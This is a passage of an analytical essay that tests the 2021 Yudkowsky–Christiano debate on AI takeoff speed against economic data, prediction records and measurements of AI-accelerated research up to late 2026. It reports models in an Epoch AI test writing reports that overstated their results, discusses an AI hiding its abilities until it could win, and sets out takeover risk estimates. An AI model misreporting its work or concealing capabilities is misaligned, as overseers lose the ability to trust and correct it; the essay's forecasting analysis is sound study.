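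Yudkowsky said this reasoning would have failed in early 2020, when it would have predicted that some country would build vaccine factories and sell mRNA vaccines well before American regulators approved them. Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of industries. He added that forecasts based on past growth already allow for "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", because past growth includes them. He thought AI would still have a very large effect after the usual losses.

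Evidence since then suggests that regulation is only part of the obstacle. Coding took off in a lightly regulated industry, as both men would expect. Self-driving cars are a better test, because Yudkowsky cited them as a technology that society would waste. Regulators in several American states let Waymo, a sister company of Google, carry passengers without a driver once its cars were good enough. By February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

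Most businesses are free to use AI but use little or none. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 16 per cent of employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Yudkowsky did include slow adoption and bureaucracy inside companies among his reasons. But better AI can gradually overcome habits and unreliable products, and Shulman expected later systems to help manage their own introduction.

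### Output so far

World output has grown by a little over 3 per cent a year since the rebound from the pandemic. It rose by about 14 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but the test for a slow takeoff requires it to double in four years. Annual growth has stayed well below the 10 per cent that Christiano thought it very likely to reach before any catastrophe.

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effects of the stock market boom. Most of the money is spent on imported equipment, which adds to output in the countries that make it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

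Software's small share of the economy explains much of this. It accounted for about 2 per cent of American output on Shulman's figures. If AI did all the existing software work for free, the country would make a one-time saving of about 2 per cent of its output. Larger gains would have to come from new software that changes other industries. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, and the coding boom has so far supported his view. He made a similar point about Amazon, which could not ship ten times as many goods just because its warehouses cost a tenth as much to run.

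### Smaller predictions

Several predictions in the logs included numbers or dates. On 4 November, Christiano and Yudkowsky went through some of the predictions for 2024. Christiano warned that he was answering quickly and that people could easily do better.

| Prediction in 2021 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: Nvidia cannot keep selling its chips at ten times their cost | Its gross margin, the share of income left after production costs, rose from 65 per cent in the year to January 2022 to 71 per cent in the year to January 2026 | Wrong so far |
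| Christiano: Nvidia's shares will do worse than those of other AI-related companies, such as TSMC | Nvidia did slightly worse than TSMC over the first year, but by the end of 2025 its shares had risen about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times | Right briefly, then badly wrong |
| Shulman: use of AI chips will keep growing at enormous rates | Nvidia's annual data-centre income rose from $11 billion to $194 billion in four years | Right |
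| Christiano: one chance in three that Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 | Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars | The likelier outcome |
| Christiano: if Tesla fails, a 10 per cent chance that Waymo serves about half of big American cities | Waymo served the public in three metropolitan areas in 2024 | The likelier outcome |
| Christiano: machine translation in 2024 as good as an above-average bilingual person typing quickly | Language models reached roughly this level for widely used languages | Right |
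| Christiano: that translation costs about one cent a word | OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about 0.003 cents a word | Several hundred times too high |
| Yudkowsky: AI companions are a $100 billion industry and a cause of moral panic by about 2031 | Companion apps were on course to earn about $120 million in 2025, amid lawsuits and public alarm | Not yet due; far behind on money |

The Nvidia prediction matters most, because it followed from Christiano's general rule about competition. He reasoned that Nvidia's lead had survived because the company had not sold many chips, and that rivals would close the gap as the market grew. The market grew about eighteenfold, and Nvidia's margin rose. Yudkowsky had called the high markup "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs" in 2021, but he made no prediction of his own, and Christiano had told him that he could not claim credit afterwards without one. Customers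 do have alternatives to Nvidia. Google trains its leading models on its own chips, and Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them. But Nvidia has kept a very profitable lead for five years in the richest part of the industry, which Christiano did not expect.

His self-driving estimates did better. Together they gave a 60 per cent chance (2/3 × 0.9) that neither company would succeed widely in 2024, and neither did.

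Translation is an example of a technology that succeeded without the economic effects people hoped for. Yudkowsky believed GPT-3 must already understand language well enough for excellent translation, but he feared that researchers might not manage to turn this into a product for years. Christiano expected the solution to be boring, a large language model with some extra training, probably from Google. General language models did become excellent translators, but OpenAI was as important as Google. Shulman thought better translation could add hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year just by making outsourcing easier. Yudkowsky doubted that it would bring down the legal barriers to migration and trade, and it has not.

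### Large investment with little growth

Ordinary economic growth by itself hardly distinguishes the two views. Christiano gave no date for the boom, and in 2021 he did not expect it soon. Suppose he gave it a 5 per cent chance of showing up in world output by 2026, and Yudkowsky gave it none. Its absence would then favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which would raise an undecided reader's confidence in his view from 50 to 51 per cent.

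Great ability with little economic growth is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano had said he would suspect Yudkowsky was right if AI looked very smart but added little value. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and in the same month Furman found only small productivity gains. But Christiano also said that slow growth of the AI industry would favour Yudkowsky's view, and the industry has grown extraordinarily fast. On this evidence, Christiano was right about what investors would do but too optimistic about how soon capable AI would be useful to everyone else.

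He can reply that the industry started from almost nothing. The combined income of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026 was about 0.03 per cent of world output, which is around $117 trillion a year. A year of 10 per cent growth would require almost $12 trillion of extra output. Even if the two companies' income tripled every year, it would take more than five years to reach that amount. AI can therefore grow smoothly and very fast for a long time before the effect is visible in world output.

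The four-year test leaves less time than this for a slow takeoff. Suppose a one-year doubling of output begins at the start of 2029. The takeoff counts as slow only if output has already doubled over the four years from 2025 to 2028. If output grows by 3.3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If the one-year doubling starts in 2028 instead, output would have to grow by 81 per cent in 2027 alone. Anyone who expects explosive growth before 2029 is therefore, in practice, predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

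In the 21 September log, Christiano described a scenario in which AI might take over AI research while having had no effect on the physical economy, so that growth in everything else came only afterwards. He considered this the most extreme plausible fast takeoff, "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". He expected instead that making computers and software, and the research behind them, would account for 10 to 20 per cent of output by the time AI took over its own improvement. The four largest investors' capital spending for 2026 is about 0.5 per cent of world output.

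## AI that does AI research: the case closest to the disagreement

Replying to Yudkowsky's story about cheetahs and factory robots, Christiano said the real disagreement was about when AI would replace the people who design the robots. He was most interested in when AI would replace the people who design AI, and he guessed that it would start automating their work years before it could take over the world. By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of this work, so we can compare what each man expected with measurements.

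### The doubling-time model

Christiano's milestone in the live debate of 14 September was an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program that helped lay out Google's TPU chips would qualify if the chips let people write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano answered that it would qualify only if the entire field moved twice as fast, with every practical delay included. He said the next doubling in speed might then take six months, and the one after that three. He added that if human gatekeepers ended up setting the pace, the milestone would be unreachable and he would have been wrong.

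The simplest version of the model adds the work of people to the work of AI. Suppose people contribute one unit of research a year and AI's contribution doubles annually. Three years before AI matches people, it contributes an eighth of a unit, so the field moves at 1.125 times the speed of people alone. The speed then rises to 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times over the next three years. On this model, people see modest speed-ups for several years before AI does half the work.

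Once AI does most of the research, each improvement speeds up the search for the next one. If doubling times start at six months and keep halving, as Christiano suggested, the accelerating phase lasts about a year. This assumes that each doubling of AI's output makes research twice as fast and that each doubling takes no more work than the last. The table shows what happens if later doublings take more work.

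| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time it takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | 12 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.75 | 23 months |
| 1.8 times as much | 0.9 | 39 months |
| Twice as much | 1 | 60 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase. Nobody knows which row describes AI research. Christiano's numbers match the top row, but his rule that crowded fields use up their easy ideas suggests one of the lower rows. He also thought that people and AI would probably work faster together than AI alone, which would delay the moment when AI could carry on without people.

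### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky did not accept that AI would gradually take over AI research. AI doing all of AI research sounded to him like "something that happens after the end of the world, hence doesn't happen". He would not be surprised if a powerful prototype appeared before anyone had used the technology to automate much research, either because earlier versions were too weak or because large companies had not adopted them.

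Yudkowsky did tell one story in which AI helps with AI research. DeepMind tentatively uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, and the next generation is much better at redesigning itself. The excited staff give it ten times the computing time, and it builds something deeply general. Yudkowsky offered this as one possibility among many, but he expected any such stage to be short. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolution. He inferred that mediocre self-improvement might come a month or an hour before great self-improvement.

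He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of the field, asking, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a feeling that things had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not say what "things" were. Christiano suggested tracking how much computation a given task needs as methods improve, or holding resources fixed and tracking how fast the quality of the results, or even the revenue, rises. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but did not see that it bore on anything important.

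METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines a measure called effective compute, which is close to Christiano's first suggestion. It compares two models by how much more computation a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computation, and better algorithms also halved the computation needed to reach its performance, effective compute grew fourfold. This gives the graph a vertical axis. But Yudkowsky expected the kind of change in which no amount of computation would let the old algorithms do what the new ones can, and effective compute would then have no finite value.

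### Is AI research speeding up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring Christiano's milestone. METR's team spent eleven weeks examining the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed internal results for released and unreleased models, data on computation and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

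Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

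METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If AI supplied 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 2, it made Anthropic's research 1.8 times as fast, which is close to Christiano's milestone. But his milestone was for the whole field. If the same share applies to the figure of 1.4, AI made the field only about 1.3 times as fast. In the simple model with annual doublings, AI would match people in about four months starting from 1.8, or about twenty months starting from 1.3.

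Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If Anthropic is right that the material could help its rivals, valuable secrets still exist in one of the most crowded fields in technology, as Yudkowsky thought they would.

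Anthropic's own statements changed during the autumn. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. In a private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup was above twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

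Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's measure of task length doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, half the earlier doubling time. During that acceleration, AI was still leading almost none of Anthropic's research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

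Totals for the whole industry can mislead in another way. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. A graph of the best AI models can bend upwards for a similar reason, when a laboratory that was already improving faster takes the lead. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it follows one company.

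### What AI researchers can do

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The ratio of Claude-led to human-led work therefore rose from less than 1:99 to about 1:3, at least five doublings in six months. At the simple model's rate of one doubling a year, that rise would have taken at least five years.

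The measure makes this change look more sudden than it was. A model that goes from doing 40 per cent of a typical project to doing 60 per cent may go from assisting on most projects to leading most of them. Anthropic also relied on ratings by its own models, though people are not necessarily better judges. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked in the report how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully, which is the stage Christiano cared about most.

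The amount of code is an even poorer guide to the speed of research. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, but research did not become 45 times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled why the two can differ. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and extra code cannot replace that work, even instant coding would at most double the amount of useful code. Much of the additional code must therefore do jobs that were not worth the effort before. A reader of Kwa's analysis thought that people now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as they used to.

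*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested something closer to scientific judgement. Models designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so a model could not do better just by being a better programmer. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The best model's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was smooth, the best model was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts at the end of 2025 and matched them in mid-2026.

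AI agents have also produced useful results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work on ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

### The prediction that has aged worst

On 21 September 2021, Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to name things that should not happen before world output had doubled in four years. One of Christiano's answers was "automated researchers who can do ML experiments from 2020 without human input". He later suggested another example, giant projects in which Google automates Google without large economic effects outside the company.

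Most experiments from 2020 were smaller and simpler than those AI agents now run. By any ordinary reading, the automated researchers Christiano described now exist, but world output is still growing at its usual rate. Anthropic's use of Claude also resembles the project he imagined at Google, although Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously.

Christiano had added that such things could happen at the beginning of the four-year doubling. If the four years began with 2026, when output grew by about 3 per cent, output would have to grow by about 25 per cent in each of the next three years to double in time. With that qualification, his prediction could still come true, but only barely. He was answering off the cuff, and the miss does not affect his main claim that mediocre research AI comes well before great research AI. But it shows that he expected automated research and economic growth to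 arrive much closer together than they have.

The same evidence is awkward for Yudkowsky. Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, and the world had not ended by December. If Claude counts as mediocre at self-improvement, that stage has already lasted longer than the month he suggested. He could answer that Claude does not count, because people still choose the goals, supply the computers and correct the mistakes. That would be consistent with what he wrote in 2021, but it would also mean that nothing AI has done so far can be evidence against his view.

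### Where AI researchers fall short

AI agents are much weaker at producing new ideas or recognising good ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent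 one.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would score 50 per cent on average and, with so few pairs, between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times in twenty, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

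The two tests of judgement give opposite results, probably because only one provides feedback. In *TasteVal*, a model runs an experiment, sees the result and can change its mind, while in *TASTE* it has to judge an idea that nobody has tried. AI has improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and its progress at AI research also seems to depend on whether results can be checked.

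This unevenness matters because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work 100 times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes only about 5 times as fast. If AI does 95 per cent of the work, research goes about 17 times as fast, and if AI does all of it, 100 times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent, so gradual automation could still end in a sudden jump.

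Christiano addressed this in "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will be improving its output only modestly, so their departure will not suddenly remove a bottleneck. Developers have a strong reason to behave as he expected, because if human judgement is slowing a very fast research system, they gain by handing the decisions to an AI whose judgement is somewhat worse. But the AI must still be a tolerable substitute, and a model that picks between proposals no better than chance is not. Yudkowsky wrote that the question was not very relevant to his worldview, but it gives him another route to a sudden takeoff, in which AI acquires one necessary skill late and no undiscovered core is needed. Against this, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

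### A slope or a threshold?

So far, the automation of AI research looks gradual, though it has happened over months instead of the years Christiano expected. AI wrote code before it chose experiments, and it chose experiments well before it could invent a training method as good as one invented by humans. This order fits Christiano's account better than one in which a system does nothing useful until its last piece is in place.

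It does not rule out a threshold ahead. Yudkowsky also expected AI to depend on people for its improvement at first. In his reactor analogy, AI at this stage is like a chain reaction just too weak to sustain itself, which still multiplies whatever people put in. A laboratory that is twice as productive with AI could be on a smooth path to full automation, or it could be using AI that greatly amplifies its researchers' work but will not do research alone until somebody finds something new.

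Two more years of data would be a strong test of Christiano's original numbers. If a six-month doubling began at the end of 2026 and each later one took half as long, progress would become explosive before the end of 2027. The slower versions of his model are much harder to test. There will be four doublings by the end of 2028 if each takes six months, and nearly five if each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. METR's estimate for a single year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a difference that small could easily go unnoticed.

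| Measurement up to the end of 2028 | If AI research follows Christiano's model | If it has a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Keeps rising as AI takes on more of the work | Stays within a few times the old rate, then leaps |
| Inventing methods the model has not seen | Each generation gets closer to the human result | Results stay poor, then one system overtakes people |
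| Choosing between untried ideas | Scores rise steadily from near chance towards the human level | Scores stay near chance until shortly before the leap |
| AI working with no human help | Makes slow progress, and later versions make it faster | Gets stuck, until one version does not |

A third possibility is that AI remains a strong assistant and progress settles at two or three times its old speed. Christiano would then have been wrong about the accelerating phase, and Yudkowsky's threshold would still be untested.

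Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads should soon be informative. If the ratio of AI-led to human-led work grew as fast in the six months after August 2026 as in the six months before, Claude would lead about 92 per cent by February 2027. A slower rise would suggest that the remaining work is harder to automate. If the share reached 92 per cent but research was still only twice as fast, that would suggest that the bottleneck is in the last 8 per cent.

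The bottom row of the table comes closest to the question Cotra identified in 2021, which was how long an AI would take to improve itself explosively without people. Epoch AI's experiment tests this on a small scale, but it works only if the models have not read about the human method. Researchers will therefore need a new unpublished discovery to test each generation of models. The AI laboratories have the most such discoveries, but they also have commercial reasons to keep them private.

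## How the two positions have been restated since 2022

In 2021, people who believed in a core usually expected a fast takeoff, while those who held the gradual view usually expected a slow one. Since then, people on both sides have come to treat the speed of AI progress as a separate question from whether there is a threshold. Christiano now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case for danger doesn't require a sudden jump. Those who still expect a core to appear suddenly have had to explain how language models became so capable without it.

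The first verdicts on the debates were mixed. Scott Alexander ended *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* by declaring the winner "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 69 per cent chance that the world would pass Christiano's four-year doubling test, about 4 points less than before the debate. Rafael Harth surveyed readers on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander called the two results similar, but the readers' median favoured Yudkowsky, so only the Metaculus forecast supports "Paul absolutely".

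### Christiano: gradual, and perhaps within a year

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted more of it than the 2021 debates might suggest. He thought that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, and that AI would probably take years, but might take only months, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable. But he denied that being "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold, and he found Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than his claims about speed.

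Christiano also answered the argument that a clever AI would hide its abilities until it could win. He wrote that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training selects against any system that holds back. An AI able to build advanced nanotechnology would therefore come after others that had done something slightly less impressive. His argument is persuasive for abilities that developers train and test, but weaker for an AI that performs well in training and holds back elsewhere.

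Christiano also expected in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. This prediction can now be partly tested. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is close to doubling the pace of AI research there. The evidence on alignment research is mixed. AI agents have reduced measurable faults in small models, but they do little better than chance when choosing between untried safety proposals. Christiano's hope that a gradual takeoff would leave time for safety work depends heavily on this prediction.

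In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

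In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published a week later, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year at about 10 per cent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. If all of that higher risk came from superintelligence, he must think a takeover is more than 30 per cent likely once superintelligence exists.

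Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited the hundreds of recent mathematical results and METR's findings about Anthropic as reasons for his change of view. Christiano wanted laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. In 2021 he expected weaker systems to give people warning, and he now treats current systems as that warning.

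Christiano's account of how takeoff happens has changed much less than his predicted dates. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's main short-term worry is still that AI increasingly does the work of AI research. He also said there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth, but he was describing how people would experience it, and steady progress can still overwhelm governments if it is fast enough.

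These forecasts are hard to reconcile with his own test for a slow takeoff, which the world would almost certainly fail if growth became explosive before 2029. His one-in-three chance therefore implies close to a one-in-three chance of failing the test within about two years, unless factories and other physical industries take several years to respond. In 2022 he gave about the same chance to a fast takeoff at any date.

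### Cotra: is automating AI research itself a core?

When Ajeya Cotra updated her AI timelines in 2022, she wrote that she did not expect a jump in generality "from stumbling upon a deep core of intelligence". This surprised one reader. The ability to automate AI development seemed to him a central example of such a core, since an AI can use it to acquire most other abilities.

Cotra replied that coding models were already automating small parts of a researcher's work, and that later ones would automate larger and more complex parts. She thought this expansion could be rapid, but she did not expect a period of little progress followed by a sudden jump. She distinguished finding a new core from gradually improving the core or cores researchers already knew.

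In her reply, she concedes that a core may exist but thinks developers already have it in a weak form, whereas Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked it. Events since then fit her description fairly well. AI helped with code before it led projects, and the share of Anthropic's research that it led then rose very quickly. The reader's point still matters, because an ability that developers build piece by piece can have the effects Yudkowsky feared once it is complete.

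Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that even people who are relatively sceptical of catastrophe now often expect AGI within ten years or less. She suspects that many of them are calm because they expect AGI to take a long time to transform the physical world. To make the disagreement measurable, she imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year. AI Impacts used the same unit to measure jumps in older technologies. This measure doesn't require agreement on what counts as superintelligence, and it tracks physical progress more directly than world output does.

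### Yudkowsky and Soares: no threshold required

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, sets out MIRI's position. It argues that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, because nothing stops progress at the human level. Its main example is how quickly AI passed the best professionals at Go.

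Such examples are evidence of speed, but they don't show that AI needs a core. Yudkowsky himself said that AlphaGo had none. Christiano wrote in 2022 that there would probably be no strong technical obstacle right around human level. The two sides had therefore come to agree on much of what would happen after AI became as general as a person.

MIRI had also become more open about dates. *The Problem* describes human-level AI as apparently within reach after recent progress in machine learning. Bensinger and colleagues were uncomfortable ruling out that AI more capable than any human would arrive within a year or two. In 2021 Yudkowsky insisted that GPT-3's weakness would disappear only after a big architectural innovation. He may still believe that, but MIRI's public argument does not depend on his being right.

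### Ruthenis: generality as all or nothing

Ngo complained in a comment on Christiano's 2022 post that the lack of detail in Yudkowsky's arguments had become a bigger obstacle than other people's failure to understand them. In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, supplied some of the missing detail. He argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between.

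Ruthenis's model was Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program given enough time and memory. A machine either has this property or does not, and a few simple parts are enough to provide it. Ruthenis thought people have something similar, because they can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe and use it to plan. A mind is much smaller than the world, so it must summarise, and each new level of summary brings new rules. A ball, for example, does not behave like the particles inside it. Ruthenis concluded that any mind able to cope with whatever it meets must have this ability in essentially the same form as people do.

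He thought language models lacked it. If a user invents a nonsense word and says it equals minus one, a model can do arithmetic with it. In his view, this shows only that the model already has a skill for handling variables and can apply it to a new name. The model has an enormous number of such skills, but only training can add new ones.

One reader agreed that generality of this kind is a yes-or-no property but argued that a system could acquire it through continuous trends, such as growth in the range and complexity of what it has learned, without any jump in ability at that point. Another reader illustrated this with a sum that behaves like the output of the reactor in Yudkowsky's analogy, which already grows steeply as the reactor approaches the threshold.

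A third reader questioned Turing completeness as a precedent, because even extremely simple systems have it, including computers with only one instruction, and it does not make them useful. Ruthenis answered that Turing completeness is only a prerequisite, and that the important part is an algorithm that can plan with any concept a system forms. A system with that algorithm could build on its own ideas without waiting for trial and error to correct it, which would create a new feedback loop. But AI was already helping researchers build better AI, and the first reader saw no clear reason why the new loop should be much stronger than the existing one. The replies don't rule out a sudden change, but they show that it does not follow from generality being all or nothing.

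### Byrnes: the core lies outside language models

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed like the human brain, accepts that language models have improved in the way Christiano's followers describe. But Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that we can learn little from this about the AI that will matter. He believes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists, that language models don't have it, and that no amount of scaling or further training will give it to them.

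Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. It let people invent farming and rockets without any change in its design. Language models, by contrast, get most of their power from imitating human text. Byrnes thinks imitation quickly takes them to the limit of existing knowledge, and that it is unclear how they would get much further. An AI like the brain would resemble AlphaZero, which had to learn from scratch but then needed little extra work to pass the best humans.

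His numbers are far more extreme than most forecasters'. He guesses that developers could train a human-level system of this kind on about one gaming graphics card. He thinks that once the method did anything that looked relevant to AGI, superintelligence would take at most about 30 more person-years of research and arrive within two years. It might come out of the same training run. There would be no boom beforehand, because nobody would have had time to use weaker versions.

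Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky about self-improvement. He argues that an AI that is excellent at AI research must already have the core, and by then it can master every other subject. Self-improvement would only shorten a takeoff that was already very short.

He answers Christiano's rule about crowded fields by saying that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. He also argues that for takeoff to be slow, there must be a bottleneck that lets the new kind of AI do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence for hundreds of person-years of research, and he could not think of one.

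Critics replied that language models have a simple core too. One estimated that a 30-page guide could explain how to build them, yet developers needed many years of research to get this far. A simple method can take a long time to find and tune, and early versions can be useful in the meantime. The same critic suggested that developers might combine a new method with language models, which would make the transition more gradual. These objections seem stronger than Byrnes's case for 30 person-years, because the brain is evidence that a compact learning algorithm is possible, but not of how quickly engineers could perfect one.

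His other main example has also aged badly. Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that had stayed unsolved despite a large prize, perhaps because nobody had found an elegant proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of Alpöge's proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That makes it more plausible that simple ideas can be hidden behind complicated ones. But Byrnes had also expected language models to remain research tools like Google or a programming library, and no earlier tool of that kind helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

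### Could evidence refute either view?

| View | Main change since 2021 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence may arrive within a year | An AI overtakes human researchers although weaker versions had barely helped them |
| Cotra | Measures takeoff by progress in physical technology | Automation of AI research stalls, then a new discovery completes it at once |
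| Yudkowsky and Soares | The danger does not depend on a threshold | AI as general as a person stays near human level for many years |
| Ruthenis | Generality is all or nothing | Systems clearly have part of it, or do original research without it |
| Byrnes | The core lies outside language models | A language model founds a company and builds it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help |

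Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's predictions always take effect at some later point, which makes his record impossible to assess. Alexander wrote that the worlds the two men predict look the same "until you are dead". One defender of the MIRI view has replied that if two theories predict the same near future, they deserve equal credit for it, and that he would count being alive in 20 or 30 years as evidence against his own. That is a fair answer to the charge that nothing could refute the theory, but it doesn't help people who have to decide what to do before then.

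The later versions make claims that people can check sooner, and recent results count against Ruthenis's. He took the absence of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence that language models were not general. He also held that AI without generality would be useless for intellectual progress. Language models have now solved dozens of open problems in mathematics, so either they are useful without being general, or they became general without the leap he predicted.

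Ruthenis could reply that the models are only recombining known methods, or that they have become general but are still weak. The second reply is hard to test, because he warned that outsiders would struggle to recognise that stage. His example of definitive proof was an AI that invents a new field of science on request, and he thought only a system already powerful enough to defeat humanity could do that. In this form, the charge that his view is unfalsifiable is largely justified.

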